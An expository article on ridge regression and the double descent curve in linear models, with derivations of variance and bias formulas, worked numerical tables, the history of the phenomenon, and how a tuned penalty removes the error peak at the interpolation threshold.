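# Ridge regularisation and double descent in linear models, and what they show about explicit regularisation

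## Linear regression, the ridge penalty and the double descent curve

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of measurements called features. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Double descent is a pattern in how such a model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error falls at first, climbs to a sharp peak at the size where the model can first fit its training data exactly, then falls again.

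The second fall in error is surprising because textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, in which error falls and then rises as the model grows. A model with too few parameters misses real structure, one with too many fits chance features of its sample, and the best size lies in between. By this account, a model large enough to fit every training example perfectly should predict badly. Double descent drew so much attention because large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. The same pattern appears in plain linear regression, where a few lines of algebra give the whole curve and the exact effect of a penalty on it can be worked out.

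### Least squares and the ridge solution

The training data consist of n examples, each with d feature values and a response, the number to predict. The feature values form an n × d matrix X, with one row per example, and the responses form a vector y. The model's predictions are Xβ, where the vector β holds one coefficient per feature. Training error is the average squared difference between prediction and response over the n examples. Test error is the expected squared difference on a fresh example from the same source. It is at least the noise variance, because no model can predict the noise in a fresh response. Overfitting is harmful when the model fits noise in the training responses in a way that noticeably raises test error.

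Least squares picks the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the targets and the predictions. If d is at most n and no feature is a linear combination of the others, the only such β is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. This solution becomes unstable when some combination of features barely varies across the training examples, because XᵀX is then close to having no inverse. In 1970, Hoerl and Kennard proposed adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry of XᵀX before inverting it, a method Hastie reviews in *Ridge Regularizaton* (2020).

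β̂(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Ridge regression chooses the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖². Raising the ridge penalty λ shortens the coefficient vector but makes the model fit the training data less closely. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero adds bias, but it also reduces variance because the coefficients depend less on which examples are in the training set. The tuned penalty is the λ with the lowest expected test error for given n and d. Practitioners don't know it in advance, so they estimate it, usually by cross-validation, which checks predictions on examples held back from the fit.

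The singular value decomposition of X shows where the penalty acts. It finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space and matching directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of responses, with a non-negative number γⱼ, the singular value, for each pair. The singular value measures how widely the training examples spread along vⱼ: γⱼ² is the sum of their squared coordinates in that direction. In these terms

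β̂(λ) = Σⱼ [γⱼ / (γⱼ² + λ)] ⟨uⱼ, y⟩ vⱼ

where ⟨uⱼ, y⟩ is the component of the responses along uⱼ, and the sum runs over the directions whose singular value is above zero.

As λ goes to zero, the bracket becomes 1/γⱼ. When d is smaller than n, the result is ordinary least squares. When d is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and the formula gives the shortest of them. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call this limit the ridgeless solution, also known as the minimum-norm solution. They also give a short proof that gradient descent on the squared error converges to it if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. Every step adds a combination of the rows of X to the coefficients, so the coefficients never gain a component orthogonal to every training example.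 Among the exact fits, only the shortest has no such component.

So an unpenalised model already has a preference among the solutions open to it. A preference of this kind, which comes from the training procedure, the features or the model's size, is implicit regularisation. A penalty that someone deliberately adds to the objective, like λ‖β‖², is explicit regularisation. (Neural-network training has a close relative in weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step and amounts to a ridge penalty when the training method is plain gradient descent.)

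A linear model with d coefficients can fit n examples exactly once d reaches n. The point d = n is called the interpolation threshold, and a model with d greater than n is overparameterised.

### What it means for a linear model to grow

A curve of test error against model size only makes sense if the prediction problem stays the same while the model changes. Suppose that p features exist in total and that the response depends on all of them:

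y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₚβₚ + ε

with noise ε of variance σ². The model uses d of the p features, and growing means using more of them. For exact results, let the features also be Gaussian and isotropic, which means uncorrelated and with equal variance, here 1. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analyse this family, and so does Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, an Oxford lecture that derives the main formulas in a few slides.

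The omitted features need no separate treatment. They are independent of the features in the model, so their contribution to y acts as extra noise. Write ‖β_out‖² for the sum of the squared coefficients that the model leaves out. The model then faces an effective noise variance of

s² = σ² + ‖β_out‖²

and adding a feature has two consequences. Some of the effective noise turns into signal that the model can use, and there is one more coefficient to estimate from the same n examples.

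In the simplest case that Hastie and colleagues study, by contrast, the model always includes every relevant feature, however many there are. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, points out that changing d then changes the problem as well as the model. Each point on the resulting curve belongs to a different task, so the curve is not really a double descent curve. The formulas from Hastie and colleagues can still be adapted to the fixed problem by replacing σ² with s².

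### Why the error peaks

The training responses are y = Xβ + e, where β now holds the true coefficients of the d included features and e collects everything else. Substituting this into the ridgeless solution gives an error of ⟨uⱼ, e⟩/γⱼ in the estimated coefficient along direction vⱼ. If e has variance σ² in every direction, the expected squared error is σ²/γⱼ², so a singular value of 0.1 multiplies the noise variance by 100.

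Drawing a straight line through two points gives the intuition. Small errors in the points' heights hardly tilt the line if the points are far apart horizontally, but can tilt it sharply if they are close together. Predictions some distance from the points can then be very inaccurate.

Very small singular values turn up near d = n and are rare elsewhere. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) explains why by building up the training set one example at a time. The first example covers one direction. The next partly overlaps with it, so it contributes less than its full length to a new direction. Once n − 1 examples are in place in an n-dimensional space, a single direction remains uncovered, and the last example has to supply all the spread along it. Most of that example's length will almost certainly lie in directions the others already cover, so it adds only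 a little spread along the new one. With fewer examples, the uncovered directions have a singular value of exactly zero and the fit ignores them. With many more, several examples add to the spread along every direction.

By random matrix theory, the smallest non-zero singular value of large isotropic data with unit variance is close to |√n − √d|. With n = 100, this is about 2.9 at d = 50, 0.5 at d = 90 and 4.1 at d = 200. At d = 100 the approximation gives zero, but the actual value is typically of order 0.1.

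According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a small singular value produces a peak only if the unexplained part e also has a component along the matching uⱼ and the test example has a component along vⱼ. The ICLR Blogposts version of *Double Descent Demystified* tests this on California house prices, a diabetes dataset, World Health Organization life-expectancy figures and a synthetic problem, all of which show the peak under ordinary linear regression. Deleting the small singular values shrinks or removes the peak, as does projecting the test examples onto the leading directions. Replacing the responses with the predictions of the best linear model, which makes e zero, removes it entirely.

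The unexplained part need not be random, either. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives an example without noise. He samples the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 equally spaced points between −1 and 1 and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 by least squares. The largest error over the interval falls until about degree 20, then grows to more than ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial has 51 coefficients, one for each data point. Rounding error does not cause this growth. The error then falls again until about degree 58. The part of the function that the polynomials in use cannot express acts as noise, just as omitted features do in the linear family.

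### Why it falls again

Beyond the threshold, the part of the coefficients due to noise is the shortest vector b that satisfies Xb = e. Adding a feature adds a column to X. The old b, with a zero for the new coefficient, still satisfies the equations, so the new shortest solution cannot be longer. It is usually shorter, because the model can spread the fit over more columns and still match the noise exactly with smaller coefficients. Hastie and colleagues give this as the reason variance falls beyond d = n, and it causes the second descent.

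Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica apply the same reasoning in the other direction in a lecture note that uses only basic linear algebra. They hold d fixed and add training examples. Each example adds an equation, which rules out some solutions, so the shortest remaining solution can grow but not shrink until n reaches d. Extra data can therefore make an unpenalised model worse. In their simulation with 1,000 parameters, error first falls as examples are added, then rises steeply as their number approaches 1,000.

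During the second descent, the bias of the ridgeless solution grows with d. When d exceeds n, the training examples span only n of the d dimensions, and the data contain no information about the part of the true coefficient vector outside that span. The ridgeless solution is biased because it sets this part to zero, and the bias grows because n examples span a smaller share of the space as d increases.

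### The exact formulas for isotropic features

For isotropic Gaussian features, averaging over training sets turns all of this into closed formulas. Kasy's derivation takes noise of variance σ² and no omitted features. Below the threshold there is no bias, and the variance is

σ²d/(n − d − 1), for d ≤ n − 2.

Above it, the variance is

σ²n/(d − n − 1), for d ≥ n + 2,

and the bias, in squared form, is

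‖β‖²(d − n)/d.

Below the threshold, the expected squared miss is σ² times the expected sum of 1/γⱼ² over d directions; above it, the sum runs over n directions. The data matrix has the same kind of random entries whether it is read by rows or by columns, so swapping n and d in one variance formula gives the other. Kasy notes that below the threshold, replacing XᵀX with its average, n·I, gives a naive estimate of σ²d/n. This estimate is too low, because inverting a fluctuating matrix gives more weight to its small values than to its large ones. At n = 100 and d = 50, the naive estimate is 0.50σ² and the true value is 1.02σ².

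The denominator d − n − 1 comes from the distance between one training example and the span of the other n − 1. The squared distance is a sum of d − n + 1 independent squared Gaussians, one for each dimension outside that span, and the variance depends on the average of its reciprocal. With k terms in the sum, that average is 1/(k − 2), so each of the n examples contributes 1/(d − n − 1). At d = n the sum has a single term, which is close to zero often enough to make the average reciprocal infinite.

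Isotropic features have no preferred direction, so the n-dimensional span of the training examples captures, on average, n/d of the squared length of β, and the bias comes from the remaining (d − n)/d.

To get test error for the family with omitted features, replace σ² by s², count only the included coefficients in the bias, and add s² itself, since a fresh response also contains the omitted signal and the noise:

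- for d ≤ n − 2, test error = s²[1 + d/(n − d − 1)]
- for d ≥ n + 2, test error = s²[1 + n/(d − n − 1)] + ‖β_in‖²(d − n)/d

Here ‖β_in‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients of the included features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that these expressions are exact at every finite n, whichever d features the model uses. When d is n − 1, n or n + 1, the expected error is infinite because nearly degenerate training sets, though uncommon, produce extremely large errors. Any single training set still gives a finite error, so a simulation shows a tall, erratic spike at these values of d.

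These results depend little on the Gaussian assumption, at least in large problems. Hastie and colleagues let n and d grow together with their ratio fixed and recover the same curve for independent features of almost any distribution, provided that extreme values are not too common. Correlation between features does not affect the limiting variance below the threshold, but above it correlation changes the error, which then depends on how the true coefficients line up with the directions in which the features vary most.

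### A worked example with equally useful features

This example has n = 100 training examples, p = 400 features and a noise variance of 0.25. Each feature has a squared coefficient of 1/400, so the features carry equal shares of the signal and the squared coefficients sum to 1. A model that uses no features and always predicts zero has a test error of 1.25. The formulas give the ridgeless test error for models that use other numbers of features.

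| Features used, d | Omitted signal plus noise, s² | Variance | Bias from unspanned directions | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.125 | 1.15 | 0 | 2.27 |
| 90 | 1.025 | 10.25 | 0 | 11.28 |
| 100 | 1.00 | unbounded | 0 | unbounded |
| 110 | 0.975 | 10.83 | 0.03 | 11.83 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.08 |

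Over the same range, by contrast, training error drops from 1.25 with no features to 0.56 at d = 50, reaches zero at d = 100 and stays there.

The peak is where expected and the second descent is large, but the model needs just over 300 features to beat always predicting zero, and with all 400 it does so by only 0.17. Most of the improvement beyond the threshold only reverses the rise in error that the missing penalty allowed. Whether the largest model is best depends on the noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that it is best when the ratio of total signal to noise variance exceeds p/(p − n − 1), which is 1.34 here, and the ratio in this example is 4. If the noise variance had been above about 0.75, predicting zero would have beaten the ridgeless model at every size.

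Despite the name "double descent", the table shows no first descent, because test error rises from the very first feature. Including one feature removes 0.0025 of signal from the effective noise, but estimating its coefficient from 100 examples adds about 0.0127 of variance, some five times as much. The balance gets worse as d approaches n. When features are equally useful, there is no first descent whenever p is greater than n. In this example, test error would fall at first only if there were fewer than 80 features in total, and a model with so few features could never reach the threshold at 100.

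### Ordering the features restores the first descent

In most applications some features matter far more than others, and people add the promising ones first. We keep n = 100, p = 400, total signal 1 and noise variance 0.25, but make the squared coefficient of the j-th feature proportional to 1/j² and add features in that order. The first feature now accounts for 61% of the signal, and the first 13 account for about 96%.

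The same formulas give the complete curve for this version. Test error falls from 1.25 with no features to 0.34 at d = 13, then climbs through 0.53 at d = 50 and 2.81 at d = 90 to the unbounded peak at d = 100. It falls again to 3.17 at d = 110 and about 1.00 near d = 200, then rises slowly to 1.08. This final value is the same as with equally useful features, because the order in which features are added doesn't matter once all of them are included. The late rise again comes from bias. By d = 200 there is hardly any signal left to gain, while the share of the coefficient vector that the training examples fail to span keeps growing.

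When the features are well ordered, then, the best model is a small one, and the error in the second descent stays above the minimum reached in the first. Belkin, Hsu and Xu find the same with n = 40 and p = 100. They call this selection "prescient" because it requires knowing the ranking beforehand. Their case of equally useful features represents the opposite situation, in which there are many features and each is too weak for anyone to choose sensibly among them. Picking features at random gives the same expected error as having equally useful ones.

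Between these extremes, the lowest error can fall on either side of the peak. Hastie and colleagues let the omitted share of the signal shrink as (1 + d/n)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. With a = 1.5 and a total signal five times the noise variance, their formula gives an error in excess of the noise that first dips to 1.5% below that of predicting zero, at d ≈ 0.1n. After the peak, it falls to about 13% below that level near d = 3.5n, so the overparameterised model is better and the curve has the well-known double descent shape. More generally, when signal exceeds noise and a is small enough, the lowest point of the ridgeless curve lies beyond the threshold.

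A first descent can appear without ranking the features by hand. Bach obtains the full curve with 200 examples and 400 features of unequal variance by giving the model random combinations of the features and increasing the number of combinations. He attributes the missing U-shape in earlier work to the isotropic assumption, which was too simple to produce one when features were selected at random.

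### From physics to machine learning

The double descent curve was observed about thirty years before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data and found that the error fell, rose and fell again as they added examples. They did not vary the number of features, but the outcome depends mainly on the ratio of examples to features, and physicists working on learning usually plotted error against that ratio. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, showing that in certain settings, and in the limit of very large models, the error of the minimum-norm solution falls as soon as the ratio moves away from 1. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also dates double descent to Opper's work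 or earlier.

Statisticians working on pattern recognition encountered the peak a little later. Skurichina and Duin reported in 1998 that adding features of pure noise could improve a linear classifier at the peak, which makes sense because the extra columns reduce the norm of the solution. In 2000 Duin published what Loog and colleagues identify as the first double descent curves on real data plotted against the number of features. A linear support vector machine, which chooses its boundary by a different criterion, showed no peak in the same experiments. Trefethen traces the rising half of his polynomial curve to 1901 and the falling half to computing methods of the 1970s, and asks whether anyone put the two together before 2019. Vallet and Opper had already done so for linear regression.

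The name "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. They presented the textbook U and the behaviour of very large models as two parts of one curve, joined at the interpolation threshold. They found that curve in several families of models, including linear regression on random transformations of images of handwritten digits, random forests (which average many decision trees) and small neural networks. In the linear regression, with 10,000 training images, the peak came at 10,000 features. They also proposed the mechanism visible in the linear case as a general explanation: a larger family of functions contains smoother functions that fit the data exactly, and a training method that favours small coefficients will find them. When they fitted ten points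 with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the suitably scaled length of the coefficient vector dropped from about 695 to about 159.

Belkin and colleagues also asked why so few people had noticed double descent. Classical work on linear models usually fixed a small set of features in advance, so researchers did not increase d past n. Statisticians who used very flexible models almost always regularised them, and regularisation can flatten or hide the peak. Vallet and colleagues had already reported in 1989 a benefit from regularising the solution whose error they saw rise and fall.

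## How a ridge penalty removes the peak in test error

Test error peaks near d = n because the ridgeless solution divides noise by singular values that are close to zero. A ridge penalty changes the divisor. Along direction vⱼ the ridgeless coefficient is ⟨uⱼ, y⟩/γⱼ, and ridge regression multiplies it by a shrinkage factor,

γⱼ²/(γⱼ² + λ)

This factor is close to 1 in directions where the training examples spread widely and close to 0 in directions where they hardly spread. The penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients most along the directions that cause the peak.

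### The variance cap and its price

Take isotropic features again, with effective noise variance s² (the noise plus the omitted signal). Without a penalty, the noise along direction vⱼ adds s²/γⱼ² to the test error. With a penalty it adds

s²γⱼ²/(γⱼ² + λ)²

which never exceeds s²/(4λ). To see why, note that (γ² + λ)² is larger than 4γ²λ by exactly (γ² − λ)², which cannot be negative. The noisiest direction is now the one with γ² = λ, and directions with smaller singular values than that add less noise, not more.

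In a direction with a singular value of 0.1, a penalty of λ = 1 cuts the noise multiplier from 100 to about 0.0098. With n = 100 examples and d = 100, the average squared singular value is 100. In a direction with that average value, the same penalty only lowers the multiplier from 0.0100 to 0.0098.

The price is bias. If the true coefficient along vⱼ is bⱼ, shrinkage adds a squared error of

bⱼ²λ²/(γⱼ² + λ)²

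With λ = 1, the model loses 98% of bⱼ² in the direction with γ = 0.1, and about 0.01% of it in the direction with γ = 10. In the worked example with equally useful features, each direction holds only 0.0025 of the signal on average. Giving up nearly all of that in the weak direction is a very small loss compared with the error it avoids, which is 100 times the noise variance.

### One penalty suits every direction

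With isotropic features, each of the d directions holds the same expected squared coefficient, τ² = ‖β_in‖²/d. Adding the noise and the bias gives the expected error from a direction with singular value γ:

(λ²τ² + s²γ²)/(γ² + λ)²

The derivative with respect to λ is zero at λ = s²/τ². The singular value has dropped out, so a single penalty is best for strong and weak directions alike, whatever singular values the sample happens to have. Write λ* for this tuned penalty:

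λ* = d s²/‖β_in‖²

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses the same direction-by-direction expression, which is exact for Gaussian features at every finite n and d.

At λ = λ*, the error from each direction simplifies to s²/(γ² + λ*), compared with s²/γ² for the ridgeless solution. As γ goes to zero, the ridgeless error grows without limit, while the tuned error levels off at s²/λ* = τ², the error from setting that direction's coefficient to zero. So with the tuned penalty, estimating a direction is never worse on average than leaving it out.

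The same comparison separates penalties that are too small from those that are strong enough. Estimating a direction does more harm than leaving it out only if

γ² < λ* − 2λ

Once λ reaches half of λ*, no direction meets this condition, however small its singular value. Well below that level, weak directions can still add a lot of test error. Far above λ*, the peak is also absent, but the model shrinks signal that could be estimated well from the data, and its error rises towards that of always predicting zero.

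In the worked example, λ* is 500 − d, and the squared singular values lie roughly between (√n − √d)² and (√n + √d)². At d = 100 that range is 0 to 400 and λ* is 400, so estimating almost any direction without a penalty does harm. The same holds at d = 50. At d = 400 the range is 100 to 900 and λ* is 100, so almost every direction that the training examples span is worth estimating even without a penalty, and tuning the penalty improves little.

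In this setting, the error from each direction falls and then rises as λ increases, and all of these U-shaped curves reach their lowest point at the same λ. Their sum therefore has one minimum, which makes λ easier to tune. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that when features have different scales, the curves can reach their lowest points at different penalties, and the total error can then dip two or more times as λ changes. A search that stops at the first dip may miss a better one.

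### Krogh and Hertz on weight decay

Neural-network researchers had this analysis in the early 1990s. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) studied a linear perceptron, a network with one layer of weights and no non-linearity, which is equivalent to linear regression. They wrote down the error along each direction under weight decay, found the optimum given above, and noted that it does not depend on the spread of the data.

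Krogh and Hertz plotted test error against the number of examples per input, with noise of variance 0.2, both without weight decay and with the best amount of it, and called the improvement dramatic. When the number of examples equals the number of inputs, the large-sample formula below gives an error of about 0.36 with the best decay. This error excludes the noise in new responses and is scaled so that predicting zero gives an error of 1. The paper does not discuss the peak itself, and the plot's horizontal axis shows the amount of data rather than the size of the model.

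Krogh and Hertz (1992) followed the same model through training in a companion paper, *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*. They found that without weight decay, noisy examples make test error start to rise after a finite training time. A decay equal to the noise variance "suppresses the overfitting", meaning this rise, which small singular values also cause. Gradient descent fits directions with large singular values quickly and those with small ones slowly, so the noise that the latter amplify enters the solution late, and weight decay keeps it out.

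In 1991, Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. Weight decay clearly reduced the squared error on new words, but it reduced the share of wrongly chosen sounds by less. They acknowledged that the linear theory gave only a local approximation for such a network.

### Effective degrees of freedom

The number of coefficients is a poor guide to the size of a penalised model, because shrinkage stops some of them from responding to the data. The usual replacement is the sum of the shrinkage factors, the effective degrees of freedom:

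df(λ) = Σⱼ γⱼ²/(γⱼ² + λ)

Without a penalty, every direction that the examples span counts as 1. As the model grows, the sum equals d until d = n, then abruptly stops rising and stays at n. Any positive penalty makes this change gradual. For isotropic features and n = 100, the large-sample values of the sum are as follows.

| Features used, d | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
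| 50 | 50 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 17.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.0 | 91.6 | 29.8 |
| 400 | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 46.9 |

With λ = 400, a model with 100 features and 100 examples has about 17 effective degrees of freedom, and this number rises smoothly as d passes n. The worked example's tuned penalty, λ = 500 − d, gives 8.5, 17.2, 35.4 and 76.4 effective degrees of freedom at the four model sizes. The model becomes more flexible as it grows, but its effective degrees of freedom stay below n.

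The derivative of df(λ) with respect to λ is −Σγ²/(γ² + λ)², which is the noise multiplier with its sign reversed. The variance is therefore exactly s² times the rate at which degrees of freedom fall as the penalty rises. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes about one degree of freedom at both d = 50 and d = 200, but nearly ten at d = 100. At the threshold, many of the model's degrees of freedom correspond to directions in which the data barely vary, and a slight penalty is enough to remove them.

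The same quantities also reduce the computation needed for cross-validation. The matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ turns the training responses into the model's fitted values, and its diagonal entries add up to df(λ). Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example from a fit to the other n − 1, but its error can be computed without refitting by dividing each training residual by one minus the matching diagonal entry, then averaging the squares. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features with randomly drawn coefficients, choosing λ by this procedure gives the same test error as the tuned penalty when n and d are large.

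### The large-sample formula

With a penalty, the expected variance has no simple exact formula like the ones for the ridgeless solution, but there is a good approximation for large n and d. Let c = d/n and ℓ = λ/n, and let m be the average of 1/(γⱼ²/n + ℓ) over all d directions, including any with a singular value of zero. In random-matrix theory, m is a value of the Stieltjes transform. As a random matrix grows, its entries stay random, but averages of this kind approach fixed numbers. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) begins its overview with this contrast.

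For isotropic features, m is the positive solution of a quadratic equation:

cℓm² + (1 + ℓ − c)m − 1 = 0

If m′ is the derivative of m with respect to ℓ, which is negative, then

- variance = s²c(m + ℓm′)
- squared bias = −‖β_in‖²ℓ²m′

Hastie and colleagues give these limits, and so do Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, for a model that uses random combinations of the features. Test error is the sum of the two plus s². Solving the quadratic and substituting puts the variance in a form that shows what happens to the peak:

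variance = (s²/2) × [(1 + ℓ + c)/√((1 + ℓ + c)² − 4c) − 1]

With no penalty, the square root equals |1 − c|, which is zero at the threshold, so the variance is unbounded there. Any positive ℓ keeps the square root above zero at every model size. The next table lists the multiplier of s² at the threshold and its maximum over all model sizes for n = 100.

| Penalty λ | ℓ = λ/n | Multiplier at d = 100 | Highest multiplier | Size d where it occurs |
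|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.52 | 4.52 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 110 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 200 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 500 |

As the penalty rises, the peak in the multiplier gets lower and moves to larger models. It is at c = 1 + ℓ, and its height is ½(√(1 + 1/ℓ) − 1). When ℓ is very small, the height is close to 1/(2√ℓ), so making a tiny penalty a hundred times larger divides the height by only about ten.

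With λ = 1 and 100 directions, the cap of s²/(4λ) per direction allows a total variance of 25s², but the actual total is 4.5s². The actual total is much lower because few directions are near the worst case. At n = d = 100, only about six of the hundred have a squared singular value below 1.

To find which source of randomness produces the peak, Lin and Dobriban also divide the variance among the noise in the responses, the training inputs, the random choice of features, and the interactions between these. At the threshold, only two parts grow without limit as the penalty goes to zero: the interaction between inputs and features, and the interaction of all three sources. These two parts are much smaller with the tuned penalty than with a small fixed one, while the separate effects of the inputs and of the features stay on almost the same scale.

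They say that they do not fully understand why the interactions are so large. A plausible explanation is that a nearly degenerate data matrix arises from the combination of a sample and a random set of features, so the same sample can cause problems with one set but not another. This fits their observation that ensembling, which averages the predictions of models with different random features, also lowers the peak.

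### The worked example with a penalty

Return to 100 training examples, noise variance 0.25 and up to 400 equally useful features. The large-sample formulas for variance and bias combine into a single expression for any penalty:

test error = ½ + (3 + 3ℓ + c)/(4√((1 + ℓ + c)² − 4c))

With the tuned penalty, λ = 500 − d, it becomes simpler still:

test error = ½ + ¼√(9 − d/100)

The table compares no penalty, two small ones, the tuned one, a fixed penalty of 400 and an excessive penalty of 4,000. The column for no penalty repeats the exact values given earlier. The others are large-sample values, which should be close at n = 100. (Even with no penalty, the large-sample formula gives 2.25 at d = 50, where the exact answer is 2.27.)

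| Features used, d | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Tuned, λ = 500 − d | λ = 400 | λ = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 100 | unbounded | 5.53 | 2.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.21 |

In the tuned column, error falls from 1.25 with no features to 1.21 at the threshold, d = 100, and to 1.06 for the largest model, so more than three quarters of the improvement comes after the threshold. There is no peak, and so no separate second descent. The decline steepens slightly as the model grows, and the formula does not treat d = 100 as a special case. Extra features also bring this benefit in the ridgeless curve, but the rise in error around the threshold hides it.

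Tuning the ridge penalty helps most at d = 100, where it reduces an unbounded expected error to 1.21. It cuts the error by a third at d = 200, but only from 1.084 to 1.059 at d = 400, the largest model. Regularisation could therefore seem indispensable or barely useful, depending on which model size is examined.

The fixed penalty of 400 is optimal at d = 100 and nearly optimal at the smaller sizes and at d = 200. At d = 400 it is four times the optimal value, because the model no longer omits any signal and its effective noise has dropped to 0.25. Compared with no penalty, it reduces variance by about 0.069 but adds about 0.075 of bias, raising the error from 1.084 to 1.089. A penalty strong enough to remove the peak can therefore be slightly worse than none for a larger model. At this size, any penalty below about 350 gives a lower error than no penalty.

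Small penalties lower the peak but do not remove it. With λ = 1 the error still reaches about 5.5, and with λ = 10 about 2.2. With λ = 100 it rises only slightly, from 1.25 with no features to 1.29 near d = 67. For any fixed λ of 200 or more, the error falls throughout the range from 0 to 400 features. As the peak in test error shrinks, it moves towards smaller models, while the peak in the noise multiplier moves towards larger ones. They move in opposite directions because smaller models omit more signal, so the multiplier acts on a larger s².

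A penalty of 4,000 also produces a test error curve that only falls, but the error is still 1.21 with every feature included, which is hardly better than predicting zero. The absence of a peak is therefore no evidence that the penalty is well chosen.

No other method could improve much on the results in the tuned column without knowing more about the coefficients. Lin and Dobriban prove that if the true coefficients and the features are both drawn at random from Gaussian distributions, tuned ridge regression approaches the best possible estimator that uses the same features and responses.

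### What is left once the peak has gone

Once the peak is removed, whether test error declines steadily with model size depends on how the signal is spread over the features. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, under a tuned penalty, error never rises with size when the model's features are random directions, which matches the equally useful features here. When features are instead ordered by usefulness, error can rise with size even under a tuned penalty.

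The ordered version of the example adds the most useful features first. The same formulas apply, because with isotropic features only the total included and omitted signal matter. With the tuned penalty, test error falls to about 0.34 at d = 14 features, then rises to 0.44 at d = 50, 0.65 at d = 100, 0.89 at d = 200 and 1.06 at d = 400. The curve is the textbook U, with no peak or second descent. Ridge regression shrinks useful and useless features by the same rule, so it limits the harm from the 386 nearly worthless features added after the first 14 but cannot cancel it.

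Hastie and colleagues report a case between these two, in which the omitted share of the signal falls as (1 + d/n)⁻². The tuned model's test error appears to be lowest near d = n, and the minimum is closer to d = n when the signal is stronger relative to the noise. The ridgeless model does worst at about that size, so an analyst who had seen only its curve would avoid it. For settings like this, Hastie and colleagues suggest using about as many features as examples if one plans to regularise substantially.

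Removing the peak does not require isotropic features. Hastie and colleagues also study features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. A positive penalty again smooths out the divergence at d = n, and with a large enough penalty the error falls steadily with model size. In a numerical experiment, *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) fits regressions with increasing numbers of features at several penalties. The error shows double descent at small penalties and a single descent at larger ones.

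A ridge penalty suppresses the peak in the same way when a quantum circuit computes the features. Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026) derive a test-error formula for this case in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*. Their formula is a large-sample limit, but it agrees closely with simulated errors for circuits of only three and five qubits. They caution that some highly overparameterised models do better without the penalty, despite the higher peak, which fits the last row of the table above.

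Even with the best ridge penalty, accuracy can change abruptly at the threshold d = n. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) find this change when the signal is much stronger than the noise and the model includes every relevant feature, however many there are and however they are correlated. For example, with isotropic features, a signal of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 100 examples, the tuned error in excess of the noise is about 0.01 at d = 50, 0.10 at d = 100 and 0.35 at d = 150.

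This curve bends sharply upwards but has no peak. It bends because the examples determine every coefficient almost exactly below the threshold, but above it there are too few to do so, and no penalty can recover all of the signal. The worked example has no such bend because the signal omitted from its smaller models keeps their effective noise high.

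## How training error falls with model size under a large penalty

Without a penalty, training error reaches zero at d = n and stays there. For isotropic features, its expected value up to that point is s²(1 − d/n), where s² is the effective noise variance. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) proves a law of the same form for regression on features already learned from separate, unlabelled data. A ridge penalty keeps training error above zero at every model size, and a large penalty makes it fall more gradually, continuing well beyond d = n.

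### Where the fall comes from

The ridge solution has a second form, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which inverts an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one. Multiplying it by X gives the fitted values, XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. Since XXᵀ equals (XXᵀ + λI) − λI, these fitted values are y minus λ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, so the subtracted term is the vector of residuals. Training error is the average of their squares:

training error = (λ²/n)‖(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y‖²

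Split along the n directions uⱼ in the space of responses, this becomes

training error = (1/n) Σⱼ [λ/(γⱼ² + λ)]² ⟨uⱼ, y⟩²

The bracket is one minus the shrinkage factor. In a direction outside the span of the features, γⱼ is zero, so the bracket is 1 and the whole component of y stays in the residuals. When γⱼ² equals λ, a quarter of the squared component stays, and when γⱼ² is much larger than λ, almost none of it does.

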